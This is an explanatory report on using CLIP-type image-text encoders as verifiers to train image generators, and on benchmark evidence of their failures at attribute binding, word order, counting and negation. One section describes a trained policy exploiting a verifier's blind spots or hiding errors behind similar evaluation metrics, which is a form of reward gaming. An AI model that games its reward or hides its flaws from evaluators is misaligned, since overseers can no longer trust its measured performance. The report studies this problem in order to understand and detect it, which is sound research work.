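# When a Small Image-Text Verifier Trains a Model: Are Its Blind Spots Inherited, Exploited or Hidden?

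## How an image-text encoder is used to train another model

A contrastive image-text encoder is a neural network that measures how well a picture and a piece of text match. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP takes a picture and a sentence and returns a single score, quickly and without human input, which makes it a convenient grader. Researchers use this score to decide which outputs to reinforce when they train image generators, captioning systems and simulated robots. These encoders also make well-documented mistakes, such as confusing which colour belongs to which object. This report is about what happens to those mistakes in a model trained on the scores.

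Suppose an image generator is given the prompt "a red cube on a blue ball" and draws four pictures. One is correct, one swaps the colours (a blue cube on a red ball), one lacks the ball and one lacks the cube. CLIP scores each picture, and a training algorithm adjusts the generator to make pictures like the high-scoring ones more likely. The generator is the *policy*, the model being trained. CLIP is the *verifier*, the model or program whose score rewards, ranks or filters the policy's outputs. CLIP will probably score a picture lower if an object is missing, but may not if the colours are swapped.

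### From matching captions to a score

CLIP consists of an image network and a text network, each of which turns its input into a vector of a few hundred numbers. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of N = 32,768 pairs and computes the cosine similarity between every image vector and every text vector. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The update raises the cosine for the N real pairs and lowers it for the N² − N wrong pairings, more than a billion per step. This trains CLIP to match each image to its own caption among the 32,768 in the batch, and each caption to its own image.

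The team had first tried predicting the exact words of each caption, but gave this up because the model learned too slowly. Matching whole captions to whole images was a "potentially easier proxy task" and several times more efficient. It is easier partly because an encoder can usually find the right caption just by detecting which objects are in the image. If an image shows a cube and a ball, hardly any other caption in the batch will mention both, so training does little to teach the encoder which one is red.

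Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned the similarity into a measure of caption quality:

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

Here c is the text vector and v the image vector. The factor of 2.5 only rescales the score. The cosines ran from roughly 0 to 0.4 and were never negative, so multiplying by 2.5 spreads them over the range from 0 to 1, and a cosine of 0.31 becomes 0.775. The measure tracked human ratings of captions better than older metrics that need human-written captions for comparison. It also scored a true caption above one with a single noun swapped (such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle") 87% of the time. This is decent evidence that the score reflects which objects are present, but it doesn't show whether the score also reflects how they are arranged.

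Later papers often use the name CLIPScore for the bare cosine. *ReCAST* (2026), a paper on a method for training image generators, uses it this way with a larger version of CLIP and reports no value below 0.26 on any checkpoint it evaluated. The paper attributes this to a general property of such encoders, whose cosines fall within a narrow positive range. The scores of a good picture and a bad one may differ only in the second or third decimal place.

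Two other common graders, PickScore and HPSv2, are CLIP models with extra training on human preferences. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected more than half a million choices between two pictures from users of an image generator, and fine-tuned a large CLIP model to give the chosen picture the higher score. The fine-tuning took less than an hour on eight A100 GPUs. The resulting model, PickScore, agreed with users' choices 70.5% of the time, against 60.8% for the same CLIP model without the extra training. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) trained HPSv2 in a similar way, but updated only the later layers of each network. Both scorers still compare one image vector with one text vector, and the extra training largely taught them people's taste in images. Kirstain and colleagues found that PickScore often picked prettier images than plain CLIP, "at times, at the cost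 of faithfulness to the prompt".

### Reward, ranking, filter

The most direct use of the score is as a reward in reinforcement learning, where the policy produces outputs, the verifier scores them, and an update makes the better ones more likely. A popular algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for a language model that solves mathematics problems, and Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, adapted it to image generators. The policy produces a group of outputs for the same prompt, and each output gets an advantage:

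advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes an output more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. For the four pictures of the cube, with invented cosines, the sums come out like this:

| Picture | Cosine | CLIPScore | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube on blue ball (correct) | 0.310 | 0.775 | +0.82 |
| Blue cube on red ball | 0.314 | 0.785 | +1.15 |
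| Red cube, no ball | 0.290 | 0.725 | −0.82 |
| Blue ball, no cube | 0.286 | 0.715 | −1.15 |

The generator learns to include both objects, but it gets its strongest push towards the picture with the colours swapped, because of a score difference of only 0.004. The factor of 2.5 has no effect, because it multiplies both the top and the bottom of the fraction. For the same reason, the advantages would be identical if all the gaps in the table were a hundred times smaller. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives larger advantages to groups whose scores hardly vary. Tiny preferences can therefore steer training when a verifier's scores are close together. If CLIP has the same preference on every prompt of this kind, the pushes add up, whereas random errors would tend to cancel.

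*Flow-GRPO* also applies the same advantage to every step of image generation. The update contains no information about which part of the image produced the score.

An image-text encoder can also train models that don't generate images. When it trains a captioner, it scores different captions for the same image. In *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2024) used an encoder to train a simulated humanoid. The reward was the cosine similarity between the embeddings of a rendered view of its body and a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". The humanoid learned five of eight poses, including the splits and the lotus position, with a 100% success rate as judged by a single rater, who was one of the authors. It never managed to stand on one leg or cross its arms. Only the largest public CLIP model was good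 enough to train the humanoid this way.

Reinforcement learning of this kind usually penalizes the model for drifting from the starting model. The penalty is a KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, multiplied by a coefficient that the developer chooses (0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*). For an image generator of the kind *Flow-GRPO* trains, the divergence at each step is the squared difference between the predictions of the starting model and the model being trained, multiplied by a factor that depends on the noise level. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) describes the penalty as an anchor that preserves the model's general capabilities.

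Papers disagree about how much protection the penalty gives. In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on a rule-based reward for object counts, colours and positions. The model reached 95% on the task with or without the penalty, but an automatic image-quality score fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without it and only to 4.01 with it. When PickScore was the reward, leaving out the penalty made the outputs collapse into a single style. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared runs with and without the penalty at similar reward levels, found similar degradation, and concluded that the penalty mostly slows training. The evidence in *Flow-GRPO* is firmer because it gives numbers at equal reward, though for a rule-based grader. The penalty measures distance from the starting model, not correctness, so it does not discourage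 a generator that swapped colours before training from continuing to swap them.

The second use is to rank pictures. The developer has the policy generate two pictures for each of many prompts and labels the higher-scoring one in each pair "preferred". A method such as direct preference optimization then raises the probability of the preferred picture relative to the rejected one. A plain pair records only the order, so a lead of 0.004 counts the same as a lead of 0.1. *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025) instead uses win rates, which keep some of the margin. PickScore's formula multiplies the cosine by about 99 and converts the difference between two scores into a probability, so the swapped cube's lead of 0.004 would become a win rate of roughly 60%.

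A developer can use the verifier as a filter, scoring many candidates and keeping the best. Gao, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search*, used CLIP, PickScore and HPSv2 this way, either choosing the best of up to 50 finished images or pruning unfinished ones during generation. They also produced recognisable pictures without a trained generator, by searching for image codes that scored highly with CLIP or a similar grader. Filtering alone doesn't change the policy's weights. It becomes training when the developer fine-tunes the policy on the selected images, and any with swapped cubes then become training examples.

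### How small, and why still in use

The CLIP model behind the original CLIPScore has 86 million parameters (learned weights) in its image network and 63 million in the standard text network. PickScore and HPSv2 are bigger, with around a billion each in total. The policies range from a few hundred million parameters to many billions. Gao and colleagues used generators of 212 million to 3.4 billion, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium has about 2.5 billion. FLUX.2 klein, a recent target of this kind of training, has 9 billion, about 60 times as many as the original CLIPScore model. "Small" is therefore relative, since PickScore is larger than the smallest of those generators, and the CLIP model that trained the humanoid is much larger than the network that moved its limbs.

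*Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes large vision-language models, which take in images and produce text, as now the main source of rewards for image generators, and as more accurate and robust than CLIP-type graders. One such grader, VQAScore, turns the prompt into a yes-or-no question about the image and uses the model's probability of answering "Yes" as the score. But these graders need far more computing time and memory, and a training run may call its grader hundreds of thousands of times. In 2021, Hessel and colleagues could already score about 4,000 image-caption pairs a minute with CLIP on one consumer GPU.

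Another advantage is that the cosine is a smooth function of the pixels, so a developer can use its gradients to calculate how to change an image to raise its score. This is often impractical with a grader that writes out its verdict. *VaLoP* (2026) uses such gradients to steer generators during generation, and raised the average HPSv2 score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.302 to 0.407. However, computing the gradients takes a lot of memory. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives 1.25 GB for the weights of HPSv2 at 16-bit precision and warns that passing gradients back through the model takes much more, too much for many video generators. GRPO avoids this problem because it needs only the score.

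CLIP-type graders remain common in research on open models, both as rewards and as evaluation metrics. In *Flow-DPPO*, a project with Tencent's Hunyuan group, Ping, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.2 klein on CLIP, PickScore and HPSv2, together with a test of compositional prompts. Their best run raised the average CLIP cosine of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.250 to 0.369. Liang and colleagues used CLIP as the only reward in some of their runs. *Disagreement-Aware Distribution Matching Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion Models* (2026), on making generators faster, measures its results with PickScore and HPSv2, among others.

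### Four things that can happen to the error

Suppose the generator swapped the colours in 30 of every 100 pictures before training, and CLIP is poor at telling the two arrangements apart.

The policy may *inherit* the error. After training it draws sharper cubes and rarely forgets the ball, but it still swaps the colours about 30 times in 100 because the score never corrected this. Inheritance also covers a policy that got the colours right before training and learned the verifier's error from its scores.

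The generator may *exploit* the error, meaning that training moves it towards outputs that are wrong but score highly. If CLIP gives high scores to pictures in which both objects are streaked with red and blue, the generator may drift towards streaky cubes until most of its pictures have them. The sign of exploitation is that the score rises as the pictures get worse. There is no sharp distinction between exploiting an error and learning a mistake from the verifier.

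The error may be *hidden*, meaning that it stays or grows while the reported measurements show none. Whether an error is hidden depends on the tests as well as the policy, so a hidden error will usually also be inherited or exploited. Errors are easily hidden when the judge resembles the verifier. For example, *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) steers a generator with PickScore and then reports gains on "held-out" metrics, two of which are HPSv2 and CLIPScore. If all three fail to detect swapped colours, their agreement can't show whether the generator swaps them. The paper's third held-out metric, VQAScore, works differently and is a better check.

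Alternatively, the policy may still learn the skill, and swap the colours in only 5 pictures in 100, even though the verifier often fails to distinguish the right arrangement from the wrong one. A score that favours the right arrangement only slightly more often than the wrong one still pushes the policy in the right direction on average, and a policy that gets 70 pictures in 100 right before this training already has most of the skill.

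## What these encoders get wrong about word order and attributes

CLIP is good at recognizing a red cube on its own. But when a picture contains two objects of different colours, CLIP is often no better than chance at choosing between the correct caption and one that swaps the colours. An early study, *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (2022), found this contrast. Researchers call the missing skill *attribute binding*, which means assigning each property to the right object. Word order is part of the same problem, because English relies mostly on word order to show which colour belongs to which object, or who is doing what to whom.

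### How researchers found the fault

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models could match two photographs to two captions made of the same words. In one item, the first caption describes a tree in a shopping cart and the second a shopping cart in a tree. Four experts put together 400 such items by hand. A model scores all four pairings of image and caption in each item. Its text score is the share of items in which each image scores higher with its own caption than with the other one. Its image score is the share in which each caption scores higher with its own image. Random guessing would score 25% on either measure. Crowd workers did well, but none of the models, including CLIP, did much better than chance.

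The image score measures how well an encoder compares images for one text, which is what an image generator's verifier has to do. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) reports image scores of 11% for CLIP, 13% for the newer SigLIP 2 and 17% for SigLIP 2's Giant version. All three are worse than guessing, which insensitivity to word order would explain. If an encoder gives two captions nearly the same vector, the image that scores higher with one caption will usually score higher with the other too, so the encoder gets one wrong. An encoder that ignored word order completely would have an image score of zero.

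Winoground tests more than word order, though. One caption, "it starts with Z and ends with A", goes with a picture of a zebra. *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) argued that many items also require common sense or involve unusual images and wording.

Later in 2022, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave Like Bags-of-Words*, introduced a much larger and narrower benchmark called ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order). It has more than 50,000 cases. In each one the model sees a single image and should score the true caption above one or more altered captions. The benchmark has four tests:

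| Test | True caption | Altered caption | Chance | CLIP | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation | the horse is eating the grass | the grass is eating the horse | 50% | 63% | 81% |
| Attribution | the crouched cat and the open door | the open cat and the crouched door | 50% | 62% | 71% |
| COCO Order | remarkable scene with a blue ball behind a green chair | scene with remarkable a ball blue a green behind chair (one of four) | 20% | 46% | 86% |
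| Flickr30k Order | same method, different photographs | same method | 20% | 59% | 91% |

NegCLIP is a version of CLIP that the same team fine-tuned to fix the fault. The two order tests use captions from COCO and Flickr30k, two collections of captioned everyday photographs. For each image, the model must choose between the true caption and four shuffled versions of it. One version rearranges only the nouns and adjectives, one rearranges everything else, one reorders groups of three words, and one scrambles the words within each group. CLIP beats chance on these tests, but 46% is a poor result because most of the alternatives are gibberish.

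The gibberish turned out to be a weakness of the benchmark. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested Vera, a model that estimates how plausible a statement is, and a grammar checker, neither of which sees the image. Picking whichever caption these models scored higher beat the best of 17 CLIP models on 9 of 10 tasks from existing benchmarks, including ARO. The models can reject a wrong caption without the image when it is implausible, such as one that says grass is eating a horse, or ungrammatical, as shuffled captions usually are.

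This casts more doubt on high scores than on low ones. CLIP did badly even though the true caption was usually the more sensible one, so its failure is real. A fine-tuned model that reaches 90% may only have learned to prefer normal English. That preference doesn't help a model choose between two images for the same caption, because a score based only on the text would be the same for both.

SugarCrepe replaces these tests with one whose false captions are fluent and plausible. ChatGPT wrote them, and people removed any that happened to fit the image. SugarCrepe then measures how much more plausible and grammatical each true caption is than its false partner, and discards cases until the true and false captions have the advantage equally often. The two text-only models can therefore do no better than chance on the remaining 7,512 cases. CLIP detects a change in the set of words much more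 easily than a change in their arrangement. A common version picks the true caption 80% of the time when the false one replaces a word, 73% when it adds something and only 62% when it swaps two words of the true caption.

### Why it happens

Yuksekgonul and colleagues blamed CLIP's training task, and tested how much word order matters for matching images to captions. With normal COCO captions, CLIP ranked a correct caption first for 50% of images. This fell to 42% when they shuffled the nouns and adjectives in every caption, and to 34% when they shuffled all the words. They call such losses marginal, which understates the drop to 34%. But the test set has 5,000 images, so guessing would almost never be right, and CLIP kept most of its performance without any word order.

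An encoder can thus do well in training by treating a caption as a *bag of words*, an unordered set, because few batches contain two captions that arrange the same words differently. Captions that would teach counting or negation are also scarce. Training therefore doesn't force the encoder to represent structure, though it may still learn to.

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested whether each encoder separately records which property belongs to which object. They used computer-rendered scenes with two objects, where they could control every combination. When CLIP had to choose between the right caption and one with the properties swapped, it was right 56%, 51% and 50% of the time on three sets of scenes. They then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read one piece of information out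 of a vector. For example, one probe predicted the colour of the cube from the image vector alone, and another from the text vector alone. The probes were tested on combinations of object and property absent from the probes' training data. They were 95–99% accurate for image vectors and 99–100% accurate for text vectors, against 12–25% for guessing.

Some of that accuracy doesn't require binding. As a control, the team trained encoders to recognize which properties were present without linking them to objects, and probes on these encoders still reached 66% for images and 85% for text. Only accuracy above those figures is evidence of binding, and the gap is large for images and smaller for text. Another experiment supports the image result. The team filled scenes with green spheres and red cubes, hid one red sphere in some of them, and trained a classifier to detect it from CLIP's image vectors.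 The classifier was right more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects, even though a red sphere adds no new colour or shape to the scene. When CLIP compared the same images with captions, it did no better than chance.

So both vectors contain the information, but CLIP loses it when comparing them. The directions that encode binding in image vectors hardly match those in text vectors, with a cosine similarity of 0.09 to 0.20 between the two sets of probes. LABCLIP leaves CLIP unchanged and trains a single matrix to transform the text vector before the comparison. This raised accuracy on the first set of scenes from 58% to 95%, and the similarity between the probes rose to 0.65–0.78.

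Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, think the problem lies deeper, in the geometry of a single cosine score. They argue that even if perfect encoders could place every image and text anywhere on a sphere, no placement could represent both basic content and binding.

1. A picture of a cube and a ball should score high with "cube" and "ball" and low with everything else. The best position for its vector is the normalized sum of the vectors for a cube alone and a ball alone.
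2. A red cube should still be closer to other cubes than to other objects, so its vector is the cube vector plus a small shift towards "red". If red is no more typical of cubes than of balls, the shift is the same for both.
3. Adding up the objects gives the same total either way:

(cube + red) + (ball + blue) = (cube + blue) + (ball + red)

The two scenes therefore get the same vector, and no caption can separate them.

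Each of the first two steps rests on an assumption that a real encoder could break. Step 1 requires only that objects in the picture score higher than absent ones. Many positions satisfy this, but the proof assumes the single best one. Step 2 assumes that "red" shifts every object in the same direction. Kang and colleagues show that small random deviations from this don't make binding possible, but a consistent extra component that appears only for red cubes would. They also conclude that fine-tuning or re-projecting CLIP's vectors cannot help, which is hard to reconcile with LABCLIP, a re-projection that reaches 95%.

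Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, tested whether the limit is fundamental. They trained pairs of small encoders from scratch on synthetic scenes of up to two objects, using the same kind of cosine score as CLIP, then tested them on scenes made entirely of objects absent from training. With 125,000 possible objects, accuracy jumped from below chance to nearly perfect as the share of objects in the training data rose from 30% to 40%. With 400 possible objects, the encoders needed to see about half. The successful encoders seem to multiply the representations of "red" and "cube" as well as adding them. This gives each combination its own component, which step 2 rules out.

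CLIP itself appears to lack such a rule. Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict CLIP's vectors from a list of the objects in a scene. For new objects, the predicted vectors usually contained the right colours and shapes, but for images they gave the right combinations less than 20% of the time. Uselis and colleagues infer that CLIP learns combinations more or less one by one, so there is no reason to expect its image and text encoders to agree on new ones. On this evidence, Kang and colleagues' account roughly fits CLIP, but not every encoder with a cosine score has to behave this way. The counterexamples are small models trained on artificial scenes, and nobody has shown that web-scale photographs and captions would give enough coverage.

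### How well the repairs work

The most common fix is to fine-tune CLIP on *hard negatives*, which are subtly wrong captions. To make NegCLIP, Yuksekgonul and colleagues gave each image in a batch its true caption and a copy with words swapped, and also put similar images in the same batch. NegCLIP scored 81% on ARO's relations, a large apparent gain, but this average counts every relation equally, even though "to the left of" and "to the right of" make up about two-thirds of the cases. On those two, NegCLIP scored 50%, against 49% for CLIP. On "behind", the score fell from CLIP's 56% to 29%, while on "eating" it rose from 57% to 100%. The big gains tend to come where common sense is enough to pick the right caption, as Hsieh and colleagues' criticism would predict.

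Later work has mostly been sceptical of hard negatives. *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) concluded that papers had overstated the improvements from hard negatives. *RePair* (2026) compared ten systems under the same conditions and found that methods trained on constructed hard negatives, including NegCLIP, did worse on ARO's attribution test than plain fine-tuning. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) reports that hard negatives often harm performance on natural data, and instead trains CLIP to match individual concepts in the caption to the image.

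How much a repair seems to help also depends on the test. In *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models* (2026), NegCLIP scores 84 on SugarCrepe and CLIP scores 73, but on BISCOR-CTRL, a more controlled test, they score 1.8 and 1.4. A module that learns to align parts of the caption with parts of the image reaches 15.1 on BISCOR-CTRL without changing CLIP's encoders. *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (2026) reports average scores across many benchmarks of 56–58% for the best fine-tuned models and 52% for the original CLIP. It warns that several of these benchmarks take their images from COCO, which is also the source of the fine-tuning data.

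Several newer methods leave CLIP's encoders unchanged and replace the single cosine with a comparison of individual words and image patches. In DCSM, by Kang and colleagues, a small network reads a table of cosines between every word and every patch. *BindCLIP* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) matches words to patches under a fixed budget, so matching a cube's patches to "red" leaves less of them to match to "blue". The gains are small. Accuracy on SugarCrepe's swapped attributes rose from 62.3% to 65.5%, but the confidence interval for the gain includes zero. On a test in which the same two objects appear in different positions, the number of pairs matched correctly rose from 4 to 17 out of 410.

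Song and colleagues found another shortcut. SugarCrepe makes some of its false captions by adding a phrase, so the shorter caption is nearly always the true one. A simpler method that appeared to beat BindCLIP on SugarCrepe lost its advantage when they kept only pairs with captions of equal length.

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-CLIP*, combine a matrix like LABCLIP's with a correction based on image patches. They also train against the text-only shortcut. During training, the model compares the same true and false captions on the right image and on an unrelated one. If it prefers the true caption just because it sounds more natural, it will prefer it by the same margin on both images, so the training rewards only a larger margin on the right image. Flow-CLIP gets 79% on SugarCrepe's swapped attributes and 87% on ARO's relation test. Its result on the attribution test is the highest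 of the repairs here:

| Method | What it changes | ARO Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | nothing | 61–63% |
| BindCLIP | matches words to patches under a budget | 63% |
| DCSM | reads a table of word-patch cosines | 68% |
| LABCLIP | transforms the text vector with one matrix | 69% |
| NegCLIP | fine-tunes both encoders on hard negatives | 71% |
| Flow-CLIP | transforms the text vector and adds a patch-based correction | 74% |

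These figures come from different papers and different sizes of CLIP, so small gaps mean little. BindCLIP is also less practical as a verifier because it compares two captions for one image, so a developer using it to reward an image generator would need to supply a false caption for every prompt. Flow-CLIP scores one image against one caption, as CLIP does, so it could replace CLIP directly.

A more serious doubt is that repaired models fine-tuned on COCO could score well on ARO's attribution test by choosing whichever caption contains more familiar pairings. *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest* (Peng, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) found that the test's true captions overlapped with COCO's pairings 79.8% of the time, and the swapped ones 41.8%. Only 1.2% of the test cases had no pairings from COCO. When the team kept only cases in which all or none of the pairings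 were familiar, the ranking of the methods changed.

In a controlled experiment on synthetic images, accuracy across nine versions of CLIP fell steadily from scenes whose pairings had all appeared in training to scenes whose pairings were all new. Two other benchmarks of real images showed broadly the same drop, with more noise. NegCLIP and Flow-CLIP were both trained on COCO, so the table probably overstates how well they would handle unfamiliar combinations. People often ask image generators for things that photographs rarely show, such as a blue banana next to a yellow plum, and a repaired verifier is likely to be least reliable on these requests.

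### Two images that differ only in binding

Suppose CLIP compares a correct picture of a red cube and a blue ball with one that has the colours swapped. All the vectors have length 1, so the gap between the two scores is

gap = t · (v₁ − v₂)

where t is the vector for the prompt, v₁ the vector for the correct picture and v₂ the vector for the swapped one. Both pictures contain a cube, a ball, red and blue, so the parts of v₁ and v₂ that represent these things largely cancel. What remains is the part that represents binding, together with incidental differences such as lighting or the position of the objects.

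The part of CLIP's image vectors that encodes binding is fairly small. In one set of rendered scenes, Uselis and colleagues found that the colours, shapes and other concepts present explained up to 71% of the variation in these vectors, while which of them belonged together explained only about another 10%. The prompt's vector overlaps little with this part because binding lies along different directions in text and images. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (Alshehri, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for prompts that name two things. CLIP's score for such a prompt is close to the average of its scores for the two things separately, and replacing "and" with "or" hardly changes how it ranks images.

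CLIP will therefore give the two pictures nearly the same score, and incidental differences can easily decide which one scores higher. If the swapped picture has better lighting, it may score higher for both "a red cube on a blue ball" and "a blue cube on a red ball".

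## What these encoders get wrong about counting and negation

CLIP is as unreliable at counting the objects in a picture as it is at identifying which one is red. Its score depends much more on whether the picture contains dogs than on whether there are five or six of them. With negation, CLIP can also score a false statement above a true one. When it has to pick the one true statement about what a picture lacks, it does much worse than guessing.

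### Counting

The best-known test of counting is CountBench, from *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023). The researchers searched LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned web images, for captions containing a number word from "two" to "ten". Many of these numbers were ages, times or addresses, so the researchers ran an object detector on each image and kept it only if the most common object appeared as often as the caption said. This left more than 158,000 images for "two" but only about 100 for "ten". After checking by hand, they chose 60 images per number, 540 in all. The encoder compares each image with its true caption and eight copies, each with a different number, so guessing scores 11%.

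The CLIP model behind the original CLIPScore picked the right number 32% of the time and was off by 1.5 on average. BASIC, a similar encoder, was right 18% of the time. In CLIP image searches for more than three of something, the top results often showed arbitrary numbers of objects, and the same pictures came up for several different numbers. One result for "nine hearts" contained the digit 9 and eleven hearts.

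Their repair adds a second loss to CLIP's usual training. For each counting image, they replace the number word in the caption with another number at random and compute

counting loss = −log [ exp(v · t) / (exp(v · t) + exp(v · t′)) ]

where v is the image vector, t the vector for the true caption and t′ the vector for the altered one. If both captions score the same, the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. To lower it, the encoder has to separate two captions that differ only in the number. It could do this without using the image, by always favouring common numbers such as "two". To prevent this, the researchers used about 37,000 images for each number from two to six. For the higher numbers they used everything they had, from about 7,000 images for seven to 1,500 for ten.

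Fine-tuning raised CLIP's counting accuracy to 76% and BASIC's to 69%, with little change on ordinary recognition tests. CLIP reached only 44% when trained on the same images without the new loss, and 50% with the new loss but without the object detector's check. Accuracy was still lower for some of the higher numbers. Many of the images with high counts are simple flat graphics, so a good score for "nine" may not carry over to a photograph of nine people.

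The repair also seems to need a lot of data. *CountCLIP* (2024), a small reproduction, used 2,000 counting images instead of 200,000 and batches of 5 instead of 32,768. Its best run rose from 27.5% to 28.9% partway through training but finished at 26.3%, below where it started.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can CLIP Count Stars?*, looked for the cause in the vectors of nine CLIP models. They compared 25 number words, from zero to a hundred, with the words "fewer" and "more". Similarity to "more" rose and fell as the numbers increased, whereas it would have risen steadily if the text vectors represented quantity in order. "Zero" was the closest number word to both "fewer" and "more". Neighbouring number words had very similar vectors, as did pictures of randomly placed circles, however many circles there were. The team calls this *quantity bias*.

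Single words are a weak test of an encoder that learned from captions. Similar image vectors don't prove that the count is missing either, because binding also takes up only a small part of those vectors and a probe can still find it. More importantly, the similarity rose and fell at the same words in all nine models, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the error is systematic rather than specific to one model. All nine came from OpenAI's own CLIP release, so it's unclear how far this extends to encoders trained on other data. But a developer who trains a generator with one of these models and checks it with another would probably miss the same counting errors in both steps.

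Counting accuracy varies a lot with the kind of picture. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) tested five sizes of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, on CountBench, with the captions cut down to phrases such as "3 light bulbs". The models scored between 43% and 64%. These scores probably overstate how well the models count, because both CountBench and OpenCLIP's training data come from LAION.

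Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025), in *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, avoided this problem by using artificial pictures of one to nine coloured shapes on a black background. A large CLIP model scored 20.5%, against 11% for guessing. CoCa, an encoder that also learned to write captions, scored 48%. But CoCa's accuracy at counting magenta circles fell from 59% to 10% when the team added red circles of the same size, possibly because it was estimating the total number of shapes. CLIP's accuracy fell from 18% to 14%. Prompts for image generators often mention several kinds of object, so these lower figures may better predict how a verifier would do.

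Small numbers are generally easier. Kamath and colleagues found this for every kind of model they tested, and it matches how people write captions, where two dogs are counted but eight are called "a group of dogs". The decline is uneven, though. In the test with coloured shapes, CoCa mostly got worse as the number rose, while CLIP did better than CoCa on pictures with six, eight or nine objects.

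Some larger models count far better. In one test in *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash counted the dots correctly in every picture, while Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model small enough to be a practical grader, was right 52% of the time.

### Negation and scores below chance

In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) introduced NegBench, a set of 79,000 test examples based on photographs, videos and medical scans. For each image, the team listed some objects that are present and some that are plausible but absent. They used these lists to write four statements, one of them true, and had a language model vary the phrasing. They then sorted the questions by whether the true statement is an affirmation ("this image includes A"), a negation ("this image does not include B") or a hybrid ("this image includes A but not B").

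On questions based on VOC2007, a collection of photographs covering 20 kinds of object, CLIP got 82% of the affirmations right and 3% of the negations. Guessing would score 25% on both. An invented question about a picture of a dog, with no cat in it, shows how a score can fall so low:

| Statement | True? | Objects it mentions |
|---|---|---|
| This image does not include a cat | yes | cat |
| This image does not include a dog | no | dog |
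| This image includes a cat | no | cat |
| This image includes a cat but not a dog | no | cat, dog |

An encoder that ignores the word "not" will give the highest score to the statement whose objects best match the picture. In this example, that statement is "this image does not include a dog", which is false. An encoder that recognizes dogs more reliably will therefore get this question wrong more often. Alhamoud and colleagues call this *affirmation bias*. They found that CLIP often chose statements denying the presence of an object that was in the picture, which fits this explanation.

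A score of 3% is far below chance, which means that the encoder consistently prefers the wrong answer. In training, this preference adds up across prompts instead of cancelling out as random errors would, so a generator given the prompt "a street with no cars" would learn to draw cars.

Kamath and colleagues found the same reversal with 800 photographs of single objects. Each photograph had four captions of the form "a photo of a [object] that is not [attribute]", three naming attributes the object had and one naming an attribute it lacked. The OpenCLIP models scored 11.5% to 13.2%, against 25% for guessing. Their accuracy was roughly 100% minus their accuracy at recognizing the attributes, so they got the negated question right mainly when they failed to recognize the attribute.

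An overall average can hide how poorly an encoder handles negation. CLIP scores 39% on NegBench questions based on COCO photographs, which is weak but better than chance. *HANCLIP* (2026) breaks this down into 69% on affirmations, 7% on negations and 39% on hybrids. Alhamoud and colleagues found no improvement in models with up to seven times as many parameters in the image network, or in the newer encoders SigLIP and AIMV2. The scores of two medical-image encoders also dropped by 16% and 33% when questions about chest X-rays involved negation.

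These tests all hold the image fixed and vary the caption, whereas a verifier for an image generator compares images for a fixed prompt. *Omni-NegCLIP* (Xu, 2026) reports results on a test of this kind, NegRefCOCOg, which pairs a negated caption with one image that fits it and one that doesn't. Three sizes of CLIP chose the right image 57% to 58% of the time, slightly better than guessing. Either CLIP doesn't ignore negation completely, or the right images also tend to match the rest of the caption better. So CLIP would probably push a generator in the wrong direction less often than the 3% suggests. But a verifier that is right 58% of the time still gives very little guidance, and the average may include some kinds of prompt on which it is consistently wrong.

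### What captions leave out

Kamath and colleagues trace these failures to *reporting bias*, people's habit of leaving out information that seems obvious or unimportant. Someone who posts a picture of a dog and a cat has no reason to add that it contains no parrots. The team searched LAION-2B, which has about two billion image-caption pairs, for words related to four skills. For each skill, they checked 100 captions by hand to see how often the word described something visible in the image. In "Jeans under $25", for example, "under" doesn't describe a position.

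| Skill | Captions with a relevant word | Estimated captions that use the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 8.8% | 1.7% |
| Negation | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Spatial relations | 0.3% | 0.1% |
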